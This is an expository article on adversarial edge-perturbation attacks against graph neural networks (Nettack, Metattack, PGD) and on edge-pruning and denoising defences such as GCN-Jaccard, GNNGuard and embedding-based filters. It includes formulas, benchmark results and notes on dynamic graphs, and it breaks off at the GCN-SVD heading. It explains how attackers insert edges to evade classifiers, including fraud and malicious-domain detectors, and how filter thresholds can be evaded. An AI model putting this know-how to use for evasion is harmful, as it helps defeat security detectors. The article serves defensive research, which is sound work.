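# Edge pruning and graph denoising against structural attacks on graph neural networks, and their cost on changing graphs

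## How changed edges mislead a graph neural network

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) connected by links (edges). The model makes its predictions by passing information along the edges, so an attacker can change those predictions by adding or removing a few edges, without altering the model. Edge pruning and graph denoising are defences that try to find the false edges and cancel their influence. Researchers developed most of these defences on graphs that don't change, such as a fixed collection of papers and their citations. Payments between accounts and messages between users form graphs that keep growing, so a defence may have to be run again as new edges appear.

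*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a survey by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), gives the example of a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters evade a fraud-detection model by faking connections to several high-credit customers.

### Message passing

Most graphs in this literature give each node features, a list of numbers that describes it. In Cora, a widely used citation graph, each node is a research paper, its features record which of 1,433 words the paper contains, and each edge is a citation. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes. In node classification, the model learns from a few nodes whose class is known and predicts the class of the rest. In link prediction, it estimates whether two nodes share an edge or will share one later.

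Both tasks rest on message passing, the step in which each node updates its representation by combining those of its neighbours. The best-known version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, defined by the rule

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

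Here $H^{(l)}$ is a table whose rows are the node representations after $l$ rounds, and $H^{(0)}$ is the table of features. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives $\tilde{A} = A + I$, which links every node to itself so that it keeps some of its own information. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for node $i$, $\tilde{d}_i$, is that node's number of edges plus one. $W^{(l)}$ is a table of weights that the model learns in training and applies to every node. $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually the one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

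For a single node, the formula is a weighted sum over the node itself and its neighbours, in which neighbour $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$. The sum is usually applied twice, so a prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node. An inserted edge is weighted by the same rule as a genuine one, which uses only the number of edges at each end.

### A node outvoted

The simplest example is plain averaging, where each node has one score and is classified by the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores. A positive average means class A and a negative one means class B. Suppose a node and its four neighbours all have the score +1, so the average is +1 and the node is in class A. If an attacker links the node to six others with the score −1, the average becomes (5 − 6)/11 = −1/11 and the node moves to class B, even though the attacker has not changed its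 score or removed any of its original neighbours.

A node with a single neighbour has only two values of +1 in its average, so three inserted edges are enough to make the average negative: (2 − 3)/5 = −1/5. A node with *d* neighbours takes *d* + 2 insertions. Nodes with few edges are therefore easy to attack, and they are common. The average paper in Cora has about four edges.

The GCN gives a neighbour with one edge five times the weight of a neighbour with 49, since $\sqrt{50/2} = 5$, so false edges to poorly connected nodes have more effect than they would in a plain average.

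An attacker needs more changes to mislead the model about a node with many edges, but having many edges protects the node much less when the number of changes allowed rises too. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, allowed their attack *d* + 2 changes for a target with *d* edges, the same number as in the averaging example. The share of targets that the model classified correctly fell from 87.8% to 0.3% among those with one to five edges, and from 100% to 5% among those with more than a hundred.

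### What the attacker may do, and what the attacker knows

A structural attack changes a graph's edges to make the model fail. Its perturbation budget is the largest number or share of edges that the attacker may change. Studies usually state the budget as a share of all edges when the attacker wants to lower accuracy across the graph, and relative to a node's own edges when the attacker targets only that node. Many also require the changes to be hard to notice, for instance by keeping the distribution of edges per node nearly the same. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, found that this condition hardly limited the damage.

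An evasion attack changes the graph after training, while the model's weights stay fixed, as in the averaging example. A poisoning attack changes the graph on which the model trains, so it can also damage the weights. Zügner and Günnemann poisoned a citation graph by changing 25% of its edges, then tested the weights learned from each version of the graph on the other. The weights from the clean graph still worked nearly as well on the poisoned one, but the weights from the poisoned graph did badly even on the clean one. Filtering the edges after training would therefore have been too late.

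Three named attacks recur throughout the research:

- Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, aims to make the model misclassify one chosen node.
- Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, poisons the training graph in order to lower accuracy over all nodes.
- The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced, also aims at overall accuracy, and searches over all the permitted edge changes together instead of fixing them one by one.

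On Cora-ML, a version of Cora, Nettack cut the share of target nodes that a retrained GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%. (Nettack may change features too, though Zügner and colleagues found that edges mattered more.) When the attacker could alter only some of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, the share fell to 67%. Metattack lowers accuracy across the whole graph rather than on chosen targets. In Jin and colleagues' tests on Cora, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83.1% on the clean graph to 76.7% with a budget of 5% of the edges, and to 38.4% with 25%. At 5% on Citeseer, another citation graph, Zügner and Günnemann found that the GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignored the edges. Both attacks remain standard tests. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025), for example, uses them to attack models that look for communities in networks.

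Neither attack needs access to the target model. The attacker trains a stand-in model, computes the changes against it, and applies them to the target. This is called a transferred attack, and it works because models of this kind share weaknesses. Nettack's changes, computed on a simplified GCN, also cut the accuracy of DeepWalk, which has a quite different design, from 82% to 2% on the target nodes. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the changes with knowledge of the defence in use.

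Withstanding a transferred attack shows only that a defence stops changes chosen without it in mind. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) argued in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that almost the whole field had tested its defences this way. They attacked seven defences adaptively, and most gave little or no protection. They grant that transferred attacks still matter for security, since a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and its data.

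### Why false edges tend to look odd

Averaging over neighbours helps a classifier because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a class or similar features. For example, papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. An attacker gains most by breaking that tendency, and adding edges is the natural way to do it. In the example above, deleting the edges to all four true neighbours would leave the node with its own score of +1 and its class unchanged, so the attacker can change the class only by adding neighbours whose scores outweigh that +1.

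Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, observed this in the attacks of the time: attackers mostly added edges, and they added them between nodes with different features and labels. In one case Nettack removed one edge from a paper with three and added two. The removed neighbour had a feature overlap of 0.113 with the target on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two new ones had none. (An overlap of 0.113 counted as similar, which says something about how little genuine neighbours may have in common.)

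Zügner and Günnemann also found that about 81% of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML were insertions, and that 71.4% of all its changes were insertions between nodes of different classes. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022), which compares several ways of scoring edges for removal, calls it generally accepted that attacks mostly add edges and that they mostly connect nodes of different classes. Most edge filters rely on these two patterns.

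These patterns have limits that affect what a filter can do. The preference for adding edges weakens when the budget is large and the graph is dense. On Polblogs, a graph of links between political blogs, Jin and colleagues counted 1,678 deletions among Metattack's 4,178 changes at a 25% budget, and pruning cannot restore deleted edges. The difference between the nodes an edge joins does not explain the damage either. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with a simple method that knows every node's true class and randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. With 5% of the edges changed, the simple method raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%. They also examined path lengths, the number of edges per node and how central each edge was, but none of these clearly separated inserted edges from original ones. They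 left open the question of what made the inserted edges so destructive.

An attacker who knows about a filter can also choose false edges that look less odd. Attackers can stop joining very dissimilar nodes more easily than they can stop relying on added edges. According to an appendix to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, the strongest attacks on every model in the study still consisted mostly of insertions.

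### Pruning, reweighting and denoising

Edge pruning deletes edges that look suspicious, before or during message passing. In the averaging example, a filter that removes all six false edges restores the average to +1. A filter that removes only four leaves an average of (5 − 2)/7 = 3/7, which still gives the right class.

Edge reweighting keeps an edge but changes how much it counts. If each false neighbour in the example counts one tenth as much as a true one, the weighted average is 4.4/5.6, or about 0.79. Wu and colleagues tried a simple form of this, in which the model learned the edge weights along with its other parameters. After an attack by Nettack, a GCN misclassified their test node with a confidence of 0.998. The model with learned edge weights classified it correctly, with a confidence of 0.912. This result is for a single node, which they chose because the model had classified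 it with the highest confidence before the attack.

Graph denoising, the wider term, means estimating a cleaner graph from a corrupted one by pruning edges, reweighting them or restoring ones that seem to be missing. Some methods do this inside the classifier, while others use a purifier, a separate module that denoises the graph first. All of these methods sometimes remove genuine edges between unlike nodes, which lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on a graph that nobody has attacked.

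### Graphs that keep changing

There are two common ways to store a changing graph. A snapshot sequence is a series of static graphs at successive times, such as one per week. An interaction stream is a time-ordered list of individual edges, each with its own timestamp. The research literature calls these discrete-time and continuous-time dynamic graphs, and *A Hybrid TGN-SEAL Model for Dynamic Graph Link Prediction* (2026) still uses this division. A static filter can at least run on a snapshot, because a snapshot is an ordinary graph. A stream has no natural point at which to stop and run the filter, and the same two nodes may interact many times.

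A temporal graph neural network is one whose node representations depend on when edges occurred. For streams the standard example is the Temporal Graph Network (TGN), which Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs*, developed at Twitter, and which researchers were still working to explain in *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026). TGN gives each node $i$ a memory, a vector $s_i$ that summarises its history and starts at zero. When nodes $i$ and $j$ interact at time $t$, the model first forms a message for $i$ and then updates the memory:

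$$m_i(t) = \left[\,s_i(t^-),\; s_j(t^-),\; \Delta t,\; e_{ij}(t)\,\right], \qquad s_i(t) = \mathrm{mem}\left(m_i(t),\, s_i(t^-)\right)$$

The message concatenates the memories of both nodes just before the interaction, the time $\Delta t$ since the last one, and any features $e_{ij}$ of the interaction. The function mem is a small recurrent network, which combines an old state with new input. TGN updates node $j$'s memory in the same way. To make a prediction about a node, TGN combines its memory with those of its neighbours, partly because the memory of a node that has been inactive for a long time is outdated and its neighbours' memories may be more recent.

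In a static GCN, deleting a false edge and running the model again removes the edge's direct effect on the sum over neighbours. In TGN, a false interaction changes the memories of both nodes involved. Later memory updates build on those changes, and predictions about neighbouring nodes also use them. Deleting the edge afterwards leaves these effects in place unless the model replays the events that followed.

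Researchers usually test these models on link prediction. In *Spear and Shield*, Lee, Lee and Shin (2023) had the model rank the true link among 100 random false ones. They reported the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of one divided by the true link's rank, multiplied by 100. A model that always ranked the true link second would score 50.

### The benchmark graphs

The sizes below come from Kipf and Welling for Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, from Zügner and colleagues for Cora-ML and Polblogs, and from Lee and colleagues for the four streams.

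| Graph | What it records | Nodes | Edges or interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | papers and citations | 2,708 | 5,429 |
| Cora-ML | papers and citations | 2,810 | 7,981 |
| Citeseer | papers and citations | 3,327 | 4,732 |
| Pubmed | papers and citations | 19,717 | 44,338 |
| Polblogs | political blogs and their links | 1,222 | 16,714 |
| Wikipedia (stream) | users editing pages over one month | 9,227 | 157,474 |
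| MOOC (stream) | students opening units of online courses | 7,144 | 411,749 |
| UCI (stream) | messages on a university's social platform | 1,899 | 59,835 |
| Bitcoin-OTC (stream) | trust ratings between Bitcoin traders | 5,881 | 35,592 |

Studies use different versions of the same graph. Zügner and colleagues kept only the largest connected component of each graph, which left Citeseer with 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges, so accuracies on "Citeseer" from two papers may not be comparable. Polblogs has no node features, so filters that compare node features can't be used on it. In the Wikipedia and MOOC streams, every interaction joins a person to a page or a course unit, so it is less obvious what it would mean for the two ends of an edge to be alike.

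## Filtering edges by feature similarity: GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard

Attackers mostly add edges, usually between dissimilar nodes, so a defender can compare the features of the two nodes joined by each edge and remove the edge if they are too different. GCN-Jaccard does this once, before training. GNNGuard repeats the comparison in every round of message passing, and also lowers the weight of doubtful edges that it keeps. Both did well in their original tests, against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Both also rely on genuine neighbours being similar, so they work less well on graphs where neighbours tend to differ.

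### Deleting edges before training

GCN-Jaccard comes from the 2019 paper in which Wu and colleagues described how attacks join unlike nodes. It has three steps:

1. For every edge, compute the Jaccard similarity between the features of its two nodes.
2. Delete the edge if the score is below a threshold. Wu and colleagues used the mildest version, which deletes only edges that score exactly 0.
3. Train an ordinary GCN on the edges that remain.

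The Jaccard similarity of nodes $u$ and $v$ is

$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of features that both nodes have, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ are the numbers that only $u$ or only $v$ has. Take a paper with the words {a, b, c, d} and another with {c, d, e}. They share two words, and five different words occur in at least one of them, so the score is 2/5. Two papers with no word in common score 0. Words that neither paper contains don't enter the formula. If they did, nearly every pair of papers in Cora would look alike, because each paper contains only a few of the 1,433 words.

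The idea came from the single-node test described earlier, in which a GCN learned the weights of its edges. Among the target's edges in that test, only the attacker's edges scored 0, and the model learned low weights for most of the low-scoring edges. Wu and colleagues reasoned that deleting such edges would have much the same effect without adding parameters. The filter needs one pass over the edges and can score many of them in parallel. It also works against poisoning attacks, because it deletes the edges before the GCN can learn from them.

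The filter was tested on 40 target nodes in each of two graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer. The targets were the ten nodes that the GCN had classified with the highest confidence, the ten with the lowest, and twenty random nodes. Each was attacked with Nettack and with three attacks that choose changes from the model's gradients, and the GCN was then retrained on the changed graph. Without the filter, the GCN classified at most 5% of the targets correctly under any of the attacks. With the filter, it classified 60% to 77.5% correctly on Cora-ML and 77.5% to 82.5% on Citeseer, depending on the attack. With only 40 targets per graph, each node accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

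Even with the filter, the GCN classified these nodes with less confidence than before the attack. On Cora-ML, the probability of the true class minus that of the most likely wrong class averaged 0.69 on the clean graph, −0.84 after Nettack, and 0.24 after Nettack with the filter.

Without an attack, the filter barely changed accuracy, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. Wu and colleagues excluded runs with accuracy of 75% or less on Cora-ML and 65% or less on Citeseer because the results varied so much. With unoptimised code, the filter added 7.5 seconds to training on one graph and 3.8 seconds on the other.

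The defence was called independent of the attack because the results were similar for all four attacks. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since none of the attacks was adapted to the filter.

### Scoring edges again at every layer

In GCN-Jaccard an edge counts either fully or not at all, so a false edge between two papers that share one word still counts fully. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, replaced this all-or-nothing rule with weights that the model recomputes as it runs. GNNGuard is an addition to the message-passing step of an existing model, such as a GCN. At each layer $k$, meaning each round of message passing, it begins by computing the cosine similarity between the current representations of the two nodes on an edge:

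$$s_{uv}^k = \frac{h_u^k \cdot h_v^k}{\lVert h_u^k\rVert\,\lVert h_v^k\rVert}$$

This is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, as they are for two papers with no word in common. Each node then turns the similarities into weights:

$$\alpha_{uv}^k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_{uv}^k}{\sum_{v'} s_{uv'}^k} \cdot \dfrac{N_u^k}{N_u^k + 1} & \text{for a neighbour } v \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{N_u^k + 1} & \text{for the node itself} \end{cases}$$

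The sum runs over the neighbours of $u$, and $N_u^k$ is the number of them whose similarity to $u$ is not zero. Suppose a node has three neighbours with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Two are non-zero, so the node's own weight is 1/3. Its neighbours share the other 2/3 in proportion to their similarity, which gives them weights of 4/9, 2/9 and 0. An edge usually has a different weight at each end, because the similarity is divided by the total similarity of that end's own neighbours.

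The next step is pruning. GNNGuard combines the two weights of an edge and sets the weight to zero if the result is too low:

$$\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \sigma\!\left(w_1\,\alpha_{uv}^k + w_2\,\alpha_{vu}^k\right) < P_0 \\ \alpha_{uv}^k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model learns $w_1$ and $w_2$, $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the user sets the threshold $P_0$, which was 0.5 in the experiments. If $\sigma$ is the usual logistic function, its output is below 0.5 exactly when the sum in the brackets is negative. Both terms of that sum contain the edge's own similarity as a factor, so a positive similarity affects the sign only through the totals used to normalize the two nodes' similarities, and the threshold does not act as a cut-off on similarity.

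Finally, GNNGuard smooths the weights from one layer to the next:

$$\omega_{uv}^k = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^k$$

The model learns $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, except in the first layer, where it is 0. Zhang and Zitnik added this "memory" because training can become unstable if many edges disappear between one layer and the next. As a result, pruning in a later layer may only weaken an edge. With $\beta$ = 0.5, an edge with weight 4/9 in the first layer still has weight 2/9 in the second, even if the second layer prunes it. The model multiplies each neighbour's message by $\omega$ before summing them.

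### What changes when the score moves inside the network

In the first layer, GNNGuard compares the original features, much as GCN-Jaccard does. From the second layer on, it compares representations that already contain information from neighbours, so it can keep a genuine edge even when the two nodes' original features differ. For example, two papers on the same subject may have no words in common, but if their other neighbours use the same vocabulary, their representations will be similar after one round of message passing.

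The same process can make a false edge that gets through the first layer look more genuine in the second, because message passing makes connected nodes more alike. Suppose the nodes at the two ends of a false edge have the vectors (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.38. If each moves a quarter of the way towards the other, the vectors become (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), and the similarity rises to 0.80. An edge that scores 0 in the first layer carries no message there, so it does not make its nodes more alike.

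The scores also depend on the model's weights, so they change during training. A Jaccard score depends only on the features of two nodes, so a defender can compute it once and keep it as the rest of the graph changes. But a second-layer score in GNNGuard can change whenever a neighbour of either node gains an edge, which affects how much computation it needs on a growing graph (discussed in a later section).

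### GNNGuard's original tests

Zhang and Zitnik added GNNGuard to five graph neural networks, including the GCN, and tested them on four graphs. Two were Cora and Citeseer. The third was part of ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation graph of computer-science papers with 40 classes, and the fourth was a graph of interacting human proteins in which the task is to predict which diseases a protein is involved in. All the attacks were poisoning attacks. For the most damaging one, they had Nettack change the edges of 40 target nodes, with a budget equal to each target's number of edges. The results for the GCN, as percentages of nodes classified correctly, were:

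| Graph | No attack | Nettack, no defence | GCN-Jaccard | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6 | 25.0 | 52.5 | 70.5 |
| Citeseer | 72.1 | 17.5 | 43.5 | 72.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv (part) | 66.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 42.5 |
| Proteins | 68.2 | 21.5 | 34.0 | 43.0 |

GNNGuard beat GCN-Jaccard on every graph. Zhang and Zitnik wrote that it restored accuracy to roughly the level before the attack, but the table supports this only for Citeseer and, more loosely, for Cora. Even there, the comparison overstates the recovery, because the "no attack" figures match the clean accuracies reported for the models in general, whereas the 40 targets were all nodes that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The right baseline for the targets is therefore close to 100%. This mismatch would also explain how some defended models, such as a graph attention network on Citeseer with 76.5%, could score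 higher after an attack than without one.

In one example, Nettack added four false citations to a paper on network architecture that had four citations, and all the false ones were to papers on artificial intelligence. Before the attack, the model classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.536. After retraining on the changed graph, it chose artificial intelligence with a confidence of 0.201. With GNNGuard, it classified the paper correctly again, with a confidence of 0.489.

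The advantage was smaller against Metattack. With a budget of 20% of the edges, the attack reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 82.6% to 57.8%. GCN-Jaccard raised it to 68.4% and GNNGuard to 71.4%. On ogbn-arxiv, the GCN scored 41.0% without a defence, 40.9% with GCN-Jaccard and 44.4% with GNNGuard. On the protein graph, GNNGuard reached 53.9%, but guessing would score about 50% because the task consists of yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer. GNNGuard had the best result in 17 of the 20 combinations of five models and four graphs (the paper's text gives 19).

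On Cora, GNNGuard helped more when Metattack could change more edges. When the attack could change 5% of the edges, the GCN scored 77.1% without GNNGuard and 77.6% with it. At 25%, the GCN scored 53.1% without GNNGuard and 72.9% with it.

Zhang and Zitnik also tested GNNGuard with parts removed. Under the Nettack attack on ogbn-arxiv, the GCN classified 23.5% of the targets correctly without a defence, 35.0% with GNNGuard but no pruning, 40.5% with pruning but no memory, and 42.5% with the full method. Reweighting alone supplied more than half of the gain, and the memory very little. On clean graphs, adding GNNGuard changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +1.6 points.

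GCN-Jaccard classified 77.5% of its targets on Citeseer correctly after Nettack in Wu and colleagues' tests, but only 43.5% in Zhang and Zitnik's. The two teams used different versions of Citeseer and picked different targets. This 34-point difference is a good reason not to compare defences across papers.

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, tested several defences in the same way, using evasion attacks by attackers who did not know the defence. Models with GNNGuard were generally more robust than undefended models. But two general techniques outperformed the dedicated defences: layer normalisation, which keeps each node's representation within a steady range, and adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked graphs.

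Zhang and Zitnik calculated that the computation GNNGuard needs grows in proportion to the number of edges, but Zheng and colleagues classed it as unsuitable for large graphs because it required calculations on the full adjacency matrix, including the zeros. For the largest graph in the benchmark, with 659,574 nodes, that matrix has about 435 billion entries. GNNGuard's formulas need a score only for pairs of nodes that share an edge, so the limit seems to come from the code rather than the method.

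### Where to set the threshold

A threshold of 0 removes only edges between nodes with no features in common, so an attacker can evade it by choosing false neighbours that share one feature with the target. Two papers with 20 words each that share one word score 1/39, or about 0.03. If they share four, they score 4/36, or 0.11, about the same as Wu and colleagues' example of a similar, genuine neighbour. A threshold of 0.05 would separate these two pairs, but it would also delete every genuine citation between papers that share only one word.

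Jin and colleagues objected that any filter run before training is independent of the training process and may remove normal edges by mistake. For example, a citation from a biology paper to a statistics paper can be genuine and informative even though the two have few words in common. If GCN-Jaccard deletes such an edge, the classifier cannot recover it.

GNNGuard compares each neighbour with the node's other neighbours instead of using a fixed cut-off. If a node has two neighbours and each has a similarity of 0.1 to it, each gets a weight of 1/3, the same as if both similarities were 0.9. This protects genuine edges in parts of the graph where neighbours have little in common. But a false neighbour can also keep a large weight when there is no better one to compare it with. If a node's only neighbour is false and has a similarity of 0.05, its weight before pruning is 1/2.

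An attacker who knows either rule can exploit these gaps. Mujkanovic and colleagues have since tested both methods against such attackers, and a later section describes the results.

### Missing features and unlike neighbours

Both filters need features that help show which nodes belong together. Polblogs has no node features, so Wu and colleagues gave each blog a unique one for their attacks on that graph. This is the usual way to run a GCN on a graph without features, but it gives any two blogs a Jaccard similarity of 0, so GCN-Jaccard would delete every edge. Wu and colleagues tested their defence only on the two graphs with real features.

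A graph may also have good features but low homophily, so that genuine neighbours tend to differ. In a graph of buyers and sellers, for example, every genuine edge joins a buyer to a seller. Deleting edges between unlike nodes in such a graph would remove much of the useful information and keep false edges between similar nodes.

To address this, Zhang and Zitnik had GNNGuard compare graphlet degree vectors instead of node representations. These vectors count how often a node occupies each position in small patterns of edges, such as the corner of a triangle or the centre of a star. Two nodes are therefore similar if they have similar structural roles, whatever their features.

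GNNGuard was tested on synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes and 3,200 edges, built from a ring with small house-shaped groups of nodes attached. The nodes had no features, and their six classes were their structural roles, such as a particular position in a house. A Nettack attack cut the GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 38.5%, and GNNGuard raised it to 71.5%. The best result came from the graph isomorphism network, whose accuracy fell from 89.1% to 45.0% and recovered to 77.5% with GNNGuard, compared with 65.0% with the strongest rival defence.

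This shows that GNNGuard can work with a different measure of similarity, but the test graphs suited the measure unusually well because their classes were the same structural roles that the filter compared. In a graph of buyers and sellers, two genuine neighbours may differ in their role as well as in their features, since a seller may have thousands of edges and a buyer two. A defender would also have to know beforehand which measure suits the graph. Another weakness is that the defender can count edge patterns only on the attacked graph, where each false edge has changed the counts at both of its ends.

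### The Jaccard filter on a malicious-domain detector

*Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) provides a test outside the standard citation graphs. The attacked model classifies internet domains as malicious or benign, using a graph of domains, the IP addresses they resolve to and the computers that looked them up. Each domain's features describe its name, such as its length and whether it contains digits.

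They modelled an attacker who owns 100 connected domains and can alter only those, by changing their names or the addresses they lead to. This is an evasion attack, and the attacker does not know how the detector works. In one version of the experiment, the detector caught about 93 of the 100 domains before the attack. Changing features hid 77% of those, and changing the edges between domains that share a parent domain hid 67%.

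Nazzal and colleagues then added GCN-Jaccard and counted a domain as malicious if the filter dropped it. The attack still generally evaded this defense. The filter reduced the attack's success more when the attacker changed edges than when they changed features, as one would expect from a method that only deletes edges.

The set-up differs from the one Wu and colleagues designed the filter for, which helps explain the result. An attacker who can edit features can also change the similarity scores. The attacker also changed edges among its own domains, which weren't especially likely to have dissimilar features, whereas Nettack typically connects a target to nodes from another class. In fraud and malware networks, one owner often controls many accounts or sites, so the failure probably isn't limited to domain names.

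### Comparing texts with a language model

Many graphs have text at their nodes, such as abstracts or product descriptions. When each text is represented as a list of words, two abstracts that describe the same experiment in different words may get a low Jaccard score. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, built a filter that instead compares language-model embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. It computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two nodes on each edge, deletes the edge if the similarity is below a threshold, and trains a GCN on the remaining graph. Apart from how it represents the nodes, the procedure is the same as GCN-Jaccard.

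They tried embeddings from E5-Large, a language model with about 300 million parameters, and from TAPE, in which GPT-3.5 writes explanations of each text and a smaller model encodes the text and explanations together. The graphs were Cora, Pubmed, part of a network of Amazon products that people buy together, and part of Tape-arxiv23, a citation graph of computer-science papers from 2023 or later. They chose Tape-arxiv23 because its papers are unlikely to be in the language models' training data.

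The attacks were Metattack with a budget of 20% of the edges, DICE with 40%, and PGA with 20%. DICE deletes edges within classes and adds edges between classes, and PGA concentrates its changes on the nodes that are easiest to push into the wrong class. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in per cent. The last three columns give the accuracy after the attack, first without the filter and then with it.

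| Graph | Embeddings | Clean graph | Metattack | DICE | PGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | TAPE | 81.7 | 78.0 → 77.9 | 70.8 → 71.7 | 75.7 → 76.0 |
| Cora | E5-Large | 84.4 | 80.6 → 81.7 | 76.3 → 77.3 | 78.6 → 79.7 |
| Pubmed | TAPE | 93.1 | 84.9 → 94.2 | 85.7 → 94.2 | 92.8 → 94.2 |
| Pubmed | E5-Large | 93.1 | 84.7 → 94.0 | 85.5 → 93.9 | 92.8 → 94.2 |
| Amazon products | TAPE | 85.9 | 84.3 → 86.3 | 81.0 → 84.9 | 84.6 → 86.1 |
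| Amazon products | E5-Large | 85.0 | 83.2 → 84.3 | 79.8 → 83.7 | 83.7 → 84.2 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | TAPE | 74.5 | 71.3 → 74.9 | 67.1 → 74.7 | 72.9 → 74.8 |
| Tape-arxiv23 | E5-Large | 73.1 | 70.0 → 73.1 | 65.4 → 72.1 | 72.6 → 73.1 |

(The paper gives two values for E5-Large on the clean Pubmed graph, 87.15% and 93.06%. The table uses the higher one, because it agrees with the drop in accuracy that the paper reports for Metattack.)

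The filter raised accuracy in 23 of the 24 cases. It made little difference on Cora and removed nearly all the damage on Pubmed and Tape-arxiv23. Two rival defences were much less consistent. One of them, SimP-GCN, raised accuracy after Metattack from 74.1% to 84.3% on Pubmed but lowered it from 74.6% to 42.9% on Cora. The rivals used the older word-based features, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the filter from that of better embeddings. Without any filter, switching from word-based features to TAPE embeddings raised the GCN's accuracy on the attacked Pubmed graph from 74.1% to 84.9%.

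On Pubmed the filtered graph gave better results than the clean one, so the filter must have done more than undo the attack. It probably also removed genuine citations between papers of different classes, which can mislead a GCN in the same way as false edges. This is likely because the smaller language models had trained on these graphs, and their embeddings closely reflect the classes. On Pubmed, 92% of a paper's nearest neighbours in TAPE's embeddings belonged to its class, compared with 76% for word-based features. Deleting edges between papers with dissimilar embeddings is therefore close to deleting edges between papers with different predicted classes. The study didn't test the filter on a clean graph, which would have shown how much of the gain came from removing genuine citations, or with word-based features, which would have shown how much the language model added.

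The attackers in this study knew the graph, the texts and some of the labels, but not the model or the filter. Attackers can also alter the texts. When Ma and colleagues combined Metattack with rewritten sentences, the accuracy of a GCN with E5-Large embeddings and no filter fell from 84.7% to 77.1% on Pubmed.

They caution that the filter's success depends on the threshold, and that graphs with higher homophily typically need a lower one. Their measurements also show that a threshold chosen for one system would be hard to reuse in another. On the clean Pubmed graph, the average cosine similarity between linked papers was 0.40 with word-based features, 0.95 with TAPE and 0.996 with another language model, ModernBert. After Metattack, the averages were 0.36, 0.92 and 0.995. A threshold of 0.5 would delete a large part of the graph with word-based features and almost nothing with ModernBert.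 Adjusting the threshold to the graph's homophily is also difficult, because the defender can measure homophily only on the attacked graph, where the attack has already lowered it. The same problem arises on changing graphs, where T-SHIELD, a filter for interaction streams covered in a later section, also relies on cosine similarity.

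## Recovering a simpler graph: GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN

GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard assess each edge by comparing the two nodes it joins, while GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN use the structure of the whole graph. These two methods assume that genuine edges mostly follow a few broad patterns, such as communities, and that an attacker's edges fit those patterns badly. GCN-SVD rebuilds the graph once from its strongest patterns and doesn't need node features. Pro-GNN learns a cleaned graph and a classifier together, and also uses features and labels. In its original tests, Pro-GNN withstood Metattack much better than GCN-SVD, but in later tests it took hundreds of times as long to run. The adaptive attacks in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* eventually broke both methods, as a later section describes.

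### What low rank means

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which all its rows can be built by adding and scaling. For example, a graph might consist of two separate triangles, one of nodes 1, 2 and 3 and the other of nodes 4, 5 and 6, with each node also linked to itself, as in a GCN. The first three rows of its adjacency matrix are all (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the last three are all (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). The six rows repeat just two patterns, so the rank is 2. A graph made up of communities has roughly this structure, because members of a group tend to link to the same nodes.

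Suppose an attacker joins nodes 3 and 4. Their rows become (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), which match neither pattern, and the rank rises to 4.

Real graphs are only loosely low-rank. In their survey, Jin and colleagues report a rank of 2,192 for the clean Cora graph, which has 2,485 nodes in the version they used. Metattack, with a budget of 25% of the edges, raised the rank by only 6%, to 2,321. Rank, which counts the independent patterns in a graph's connections, is therefore a weak sign of an attack, and a defender also needs to know how strong each pattern is.

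### GCN-SVD

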